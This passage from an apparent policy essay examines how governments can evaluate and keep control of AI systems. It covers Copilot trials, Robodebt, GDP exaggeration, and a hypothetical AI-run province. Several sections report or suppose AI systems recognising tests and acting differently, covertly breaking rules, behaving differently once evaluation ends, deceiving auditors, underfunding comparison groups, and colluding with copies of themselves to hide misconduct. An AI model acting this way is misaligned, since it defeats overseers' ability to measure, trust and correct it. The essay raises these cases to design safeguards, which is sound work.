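British government departments have published several newer trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general AI assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches documents. Helping staff falls far short of delegating decisions to AI, but the trials are a good guide to the kind of evidence governments collect to find out whether AI works.

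For three months at the end of 2024, the UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). This figure is based on answers from 7,115 users, who each picked a range, such as "more than an hour", for the time they thought they had saved. The experiment did not compare them with a similar group working without Copilot.

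The evaluation with the best comparison is *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). The department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence, and used their answers to estimate how much less time the users spent on eight routine tasks. The estimate was 10 minutes before any adjustment and stayed between 10 and 12 minutes after adjustments for grade, age, type of job and health. It rose to 19 minutes when the department also adjusted for interest in AI.

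The department's explanation is that enthusiasts spend longer on such tasks anyway, which hides part of what Copilot saves them. That may be right, but staff reported their earlier interest in AI after months of using the tool, and the department accepts that using it could have changed their answers. Adjusting for this interest moved the 95 per cent confidence interval from 9–14 minutes to 17–22 minutes, so one choice about the statistical model shifted the estimate by more than the survey's margin of error.

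It isn't clear what the 19 minutes measure. The department presents them as the total saved in a day, but it calculated the figure as an average across the eight tasks. Its estimates for the separate tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average 19. They add up to 155 minutes, which would mean that users saved over two and a half hours a day, but only 30 per cent of users claimed to save more than one hour.

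The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measured time savings more strictly, using diaries kept by 300 users. It counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This changed the estimate for generating images from 1.5 hours saved per task to half an hour lost, and reduced the estimated saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6.

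The same department also watched 11 people do set tasks, and an analyst marked the work blind:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

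With so few people, a difference in skill could explain any row. Still, the Excel result conflicts with the diaries, in which users reported saving time on data analysis. The department found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on this, so this isn't evidence of no effect. It had given about 30 per cent of its 1,000 licences to staff picked at random, and with little extra effort it could have run a proper randomised trial by measuring the same work among similar staff who weren't picked.

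People can be quite wrong about their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and the slowdown may well be gone. The programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much time a system saves them.

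Ministers are still not much more careful about crediting AI with gains. In October 2026 the British government announced savings of £16 billion for the previous financial year and credited AI with part of the improvement (Wired-Gov, *£16 billion productivity boost delivers better value and better services for taxpayers*). Its examples include a lesson-planning tool that saves teachers about three hours a week and a tax assistant that handled 6.3 million interactions. The announcement gives no estimate of what would have happened without the tools, and the total also includes savings from redesigning health services. The number of interactions also doesn't show whether the assistant helped, since a taxpayer who asks the same question four times is counted four times.

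If the province measured its system this way, it would ask budget officials whether the system had made their work easier. They would probably say yes, and they could be right, but the figures wouldn't include patients in the valley that lost its clinic.

### Whether the result would still hold

A trial measures one version of a system, and the Department for Work and Pensions warns that later versions of Copilot may perform differently from the one it tested. Evaluation is also much slower than software development. The Department for Business and Trade tried another assistant, Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025 and published its evaluation in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that Redbox saved time on some tasks but that data analysis took longer. An official reading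 the evaluation now would be choosing among quite different tools.

If a supplier replaces its model every six months, the province's two-year trial covers four versions, and the next budget comes from a fifth. The province could keep using the version it tested, but it would give up every later improvement. Or it could run the old and new versions on the same files and count how many budgets change. If 99 per cent stay the same, most of the trial's evidence probably still applies, though the other 1 per cent may include the budget of a clinic that a valley can't do without.

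The setting changes too. A system that did well while nurses were easy to hire may do badly in a shortage, and a pandemic could make two years of data nearly useless. Here opacity does weaken premise 4. If officials knew that the gain came from shorter waits at clinics, they would expect it to carry over to places with long waits and to disappear where waits are already short. They can measure whether waits fell, which helps, but if they don't know what the system was responding to, they can't tell which changes would stop it from working.

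A further difficulty is that AI systems, unlike drugs, may behave differently when they detect a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it mentioned a test and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, though nobody could say exactly how much.

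Those scenarios were artificial, and the models are now old. A district trial is also harder to dismiss as a test, because the clinics and patients are real. But a system could learn when the evaluation ends. If its rewards stop at the two-year review, it could govern differently in year three without deceiving anyone, and officials would find out only from the results.

The obvious precaution is to continue the trial indefinitely by keeping ten of the province's 94 districts outside the system, which would also leave some officials who still know how to write a budget. But with 100 interviews in each district, comparing those ten with the other 84 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 points or more, so the system's entire gain of 0.2 could disappear undetected. Keeping more districts outside would give better evidence, but if the system really is better, more people would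 go without its benefits.

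## Who checks the claim

A well-designed trial is not enough if the people making the claim also control the data. Suppose the invented province's finance department runs the AI system, commissions the life satisfaction survey and announces the results. If it drops a few districts with poor results from the sample, or lets the system choose the survey dates, the answer can be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. Premise 4 requires that the public can know the system caused the gain, so someone with no stake in the answer has to be able to check the claim.

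### Official growth and night lights

Governments are tempted to exaggerate their results. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the economist Luis Martinez (2022) estimated how much they exaggerate when little restrains them. He compared official growth figures with satellite records of light at night, which increases as economies grow and which governments can't easily fake. His data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper.

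Light is a rough guide to any one country's income, so Martinez looked at the relationship between the two. He asked whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), describes the regression, which in symbols is

$$\ln \mathrm{GDP}_{it}=\beta\ln L_{it}+\gamma\,(A_{it}\times\ln L_{it})+\delta A_{it}+\mu_i+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

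Here $L$ is the light from country $i$ in year $t$, and $A$ is how autocratic the country is. $\mu$ absorbs lasting differences between countries, $\tau$ absorbs changes that affect the whole world, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. If autocracies reported as honestly as democracies, $\gamma$ should be about zero, but it was positive. If 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in a democracy, it would go with about 4 per cent more in an autocracy.

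Luis Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so they would report true growth of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent. In official figures, only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries of the period were democracies. After his adjustment, ten were, he told the Harris School of Public Policy in *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022).

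The link between light and output might differ in autocracies for an innocent reason, for instance because they bring electricity to villages at a different pace. The draft tests several such explanations, including urbanisation, weak statistical offices and changes in industry, and none accounts for the gap.

The gap is larger in years of low growth and before elections. It appears in investment and government spending, which statisticians estimate from the government's own information, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. This pattern is the most persuasive evidence, and deliberate exaggeration explains it better than any alternative proposed, although the method can't prove that any single country exaggerated.

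No outsider independently records what the province's survey measures, and the same is true of government spending. Elections alone don't remove the temptation to overstate results. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues applied the night-lights method to democracies and found that an overstatement of about 1 per cent was associated with a later rise of 0.5 per cent in voters' support for the incumbent.

### Robodebt

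Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used averaged incomes to demand benefits back, began with a claim about savings that nobody had properly tested. In 2015 the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The intended savings eventually rose to A$4.7 billion, InQueensland reported in *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). The Commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million, in a passage the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

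The estimate started from 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records over three financial years. But a mismatch needn't mean an overpayment, because entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files from each year by hand, and the Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money.

In late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that the system would average the incomes of most of the others. The government launched the full scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017 it had used averaging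 to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into the scheme. Officials first supplied only new legal advice that supported averaging. When pressed, they handed over the 2014 advice and untruthfully said the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and it ran until 2019. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared the other four people it investigated. A tribunal had also ruled against averaging in many cases without stopping the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels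 systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Averaging is a simple rule that anyone with a set of payslips could have tested, so the fault lay in the checking and not in machine learning. Readable models are therefore not always enough protection. But the rule's simplicity did help outsiders. Within about three months of the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service had told the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. If a learned pattern had produced the debts, the council could have shown that many were wrong but not why.

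### Keeping the measurements away from the operator

The cheapest safeguard is to fix the measures and the threshold for success before the system starts. Suppose the province tracks 20 separate things and the system affects none of them. At the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each still has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to improve. There is then about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.975^20), and officials could announce only that one. But fixing the measures early commits the assembly to a test that a pandemic could make useless. The safeguard also fails if the operator writes the test, as ministry teams in the UAE do when they set the indicators for their own AI programmes.

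Michael Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a review at the end comes too late because designers have already settled what the system optimises. He wants governments to set those objectives in advance, along with thresholds that trigger human review or an automatic pause. If clinic waits in the province doubled in month five, a pause would be useful because nobody would have to wait for the two-year figures before acting. But a badly chosen threshold would stop a good system every time there was a flu epidemic.

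An independent statistical office runs the survey in place of the operator. It draws the sample, chooses the dates and publishes the results on a day announced beforehand. If the office interviews 100 people in each of 94 districts at 50 euros an interview, each round costs 470,000 euros. The office can still fail if the assembly cuts its budget or appoints a loyal director, or if it relies on waiting times recorded by clinics that the system funds. Outside standards may help, since Martinez's draft found no sign of exaggeration among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's data standard, though honest governments may be more willing to sign up.

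For a stronger check, the office can compare the system's claims with *withheld indicators*, which are welfare measures that the system is neither trained on nor rewarded for. Martinez could use night lights this way because few governments in the 1990s would have expected anyone to judge their growth figures by satellite. The province could use school absences, sleeping-pill prescriptions or the number of people who move away. If life satisfaction really rose by 0.2 points, some of these measures should improve and few should get worse.

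The office could publish a list of 30 possible indicators and, after two years, draw lots to choose which ones to use. If the system has done harm that would show up in 6 of the 30, drawing 5 leaves a 30 per cent chance of missing all 6. Drawing 10 lowers that chance to about 7 per cent, but the office has to pay for twice as many measurements. The assembly can debate the list in public without knowing which indicators the office will draw.

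The main weakness of a withheld indicator is that using it reveals it. Once a review has used school absences to decide the system's future, the supplier has a reason to train the next version on them, so the office will keep needing new indicators. An indicator can also be too crude to show a real gain. John Gibson's *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* reports that the older satellite data, which Martinez used, are blurred and can't distinguish between very bright places, and that newer data predict the GDP of European regions much better. A flat indicator is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the survey is false.

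### Giving outsiders access

The Ombudsman had to judge Robodebt largely from what the departments chose to hand over. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, a stronger power to demand information, and a log of communications with the department. Auditors of an AI system need the right to question staff and to take what they want, including an exact copy of the model, its logs, its training rewards and its data. In the province, they could then check whether the system was ever given the list of people in the survey, and whether the budgets in its log match the money that clinics received.

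Auditors who understand such systems are scarce and therefore expensive, and each extra copy of the model is another that could be stolen. Audits can also be less independent than they look, because a supplier has some influence over what auditors write if it pays them or, as OpenAI did with METR, approves their text before publication. Even with a complete copy of the model, auditors may be unable to tell why it favoured one valley.

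Publishing the data and calculations lets other researchers repeat the analysis. This matters because honest analysts can reach very different results. One adjustment, for example, nearly doubled the British estimate of time saved by Copilot. But in a district of 10,600 people, someone's age, job and number of children may be enough to identify them, so the province might have to let researchers use the full data only in a secure room. Repeating the analysis also can't detect false survey answers, since a second team using the same answers will get the same false result. A small second survey by a different organisation would be a better test of the answers.

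### Keeping the power to stop

Keeping some districts under human administration for comparison lets evaluators measure the system's effect for as long as it governs. This disadvantages whichever districts get the worse government, and the comparison is hard to keep fair. If the system can move money between districts, it can underfund the comparison group and look better without improving anything. The assembly therefore has to fix each group's funding by a formula that the system can't change. Officials in the comparison districts may also start asking a chatbot for budget advice, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

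With an expiry date, the system's authority ends if politicians can't agree to renew it. Suppose that in an assembly of 60 members, 25 want to keep the system, 25 want to end it and 10 abstain. The system stays if its authority is permanent and ending it takes 31 votes, but it goes if its authority lapses unless 31 members vote to renew it. The second rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim that good results justify the system, and the argument from results depends on their bearing it. The rule makes the province somewhat less stable, since clinics can't plan far ahead. It fails if renewal becomes a formality, or if members are afraid to let the authority lapse because nobody else can write the budget.

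The province can guard against that last danger by keeping staff who could take over from the system. Employing 20 budget officials at 70,000 euros each costs 1.4 million euros a year, or 1.40 euros per inhabitant. They should run the comparison districts to stay in practice, but 20 people who can handle ten districts may be overwhelmed by 94. The province could find out by having them write full budgets for a few of the system's districts every year, and by checking that their computers still work when the supplier's are off.

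### What governments had in 2026

These safeguards were only partly in place. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, said in September that AI's capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission's recommendations on AI were more cautious. It recommended that algorithms be open to independent experts, but asked the government only to "consider" a body to audit automated decisions.

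Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities, a proposal Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed in June. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an identity would record whom an agent acts for and what it may do, such as view data, prepare a document or make payments up to a limit. DigiconAsia noted that enforcement, liability and timing were unresolved. In the province, such an identity would help auditors establish which agent had moved the survey to June and who had authorised it, but not whether anyone's life had improved.

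An audit of a model's safety also differs from an evaluation of a policy's effects. Illinois's audit law, which is aimed at large AI developers, concerns the safety of their models. A safety auditor checks whether a model breaks rules, resists correction or lets hackers take control. An evaluator checks whether patients are healthier than they would have been without the policy. These checks require different skills, and the province needs both because a model could pass every safety test and still close the wrong clinics, or write excellent budgets and still be easy to hijack.

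American regulation of medical devices comes closest to combining them. Makers of AI devices have to show that a device is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration then collects reports of harm and can withdraw its approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates this system's accountability as strong. But about three quarters of the more than 1,250 devices authorised by early 2025 were for radiology. Doctors can often confirm later whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but no later test shows whether a province should have spent more on buses.

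### The province's review after two years

Suppose the province had arranged all this in advance. It chooses 47 districts by lot to put under the system and leaves 47 with the old budget office. The system's mandate lapses three months after the two-year survey unless the assembly renews it. With 100 interviews in each district, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.14 points. If life satisfaction reaches 7.0 under the system and stays at 6.8 in the other districts, the gain is between 0.06 and 0.34 points. If it reaches 6.9 in the other districts, the range is −0.04 to 0.24, and the system may have had no effect.

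The assembly agreed beforehand what would follow from each finding:

| Finding | What happens to the mandate |
|---|---|
| The gain is clearly above zero, the withheld indicators broadly agree, and the auditors find no tampering. | Extend it for two years and keep the comparison districts. |
| The gain could be due to chance. | Narrow it. The system proposes budgets and officials decide. |
| Life satisfaction rose, but withheld indicators for some services got worse. | Narrow it. Officials take back those services while auditors investigate. |
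| The average rose, but some valleys lost more than the assembly allows. | Narrow it. The assembly decides how to divide money between valleys. |
| The gain came from spent reserves or skipped repairs. | End it. |
| People are clearly worse off than in the comparison districts. | End it. |
| The operator, the supplier or the system altered data or hid logs. | End it, whatever the score. |

An inconclusive result narrows the mandate instead of ending it because a trial of this size would miss a true gain of 0.2 about one time in five. Altered data has to end the mandate even if the system is good, because a supplier that risked only a second review would have little to lose by cheating. A single dishonest employee could then end the mandate of a useful system, but the province can limit that damage by letting the supplier apply again with a new trial. An extension lasts only two years because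 some harms take ten years to appear.

Before anyone looks at the scores, the fallback staff should write budgets for three of the system's districts, chosen at random. If they can't, the province has no real power to end the mandate and should extend it by no more than six months while it rebuilds the office.

The province as first described had none of these arrangements. It had only its own survey and a comparison with two years earlier, so premise 4 is unproven there. But with these arrangements, the public could have good evidence that an opaque system had raised life satisfaction over two years, even if nobody could explain any of its budgets.

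### When the system is more able than its checkers

All these safeguards assume that people can still outwit or at least contain the system. Rost compares six existing arrangements for governing AI and argues that opacity becomes a different kind of problem as systems become more capable. Disclosure would largely solve the problem with COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest hardly better than untrained volunteers do. It wouldn't be enough for the most capable models, because they can detect a test and adjust their behaviour even when people have full access to their internals. Rost rated all six cases himself, and acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable models may look weak simply because companies designed them to be voluntary.

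People can often check work that they couldn't have done. An official who could never find the best timetable for 200 buses can confirm that a proposed one doesn't put a driver on two buses at once. She can't rule out a better timetable, but the comparison districts partly make up for that, because they let the office measure how the system's choices turn out without following its reasoning. A more capable system could undermine this measurement by guessing which indicators the office will draw, or by persuading an auditor that a gap in the log is harmless. The office should therefore keep its sample and indicators on computers that the system can't reach, and avoid discussing them with anyone who works with the system.

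Other AI systems could help by reading every log entry, which no human team could do. Suppose one checker catches 80 per cent of 1,000 faulty decisions and misses 200. A second checker with the same catch rate that fails independently would catch 160 of those and leave 40. But if it was trained on the same data and misses the same kinds of fault, it might catch none of them. Two copies of a model may also cooperate to hide misconduct, as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to arrange.

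Auditors can test an AI checker without understanding how it works by planting 100 faulty budgets among the real ones and counting how many it flags. This measures how well it finds the kinds of faults people thought to plant, but a system more capable than the auditors might make faults they didn't think of. The province can therefore use AI checkers to flag possible faults, but it shouldn't rely on them to certify that a system is sound. One full-time officer can rework 600 flagged benefit decisions a year, whereas wrongly certifying a harmful system could leave it in power for another two years.
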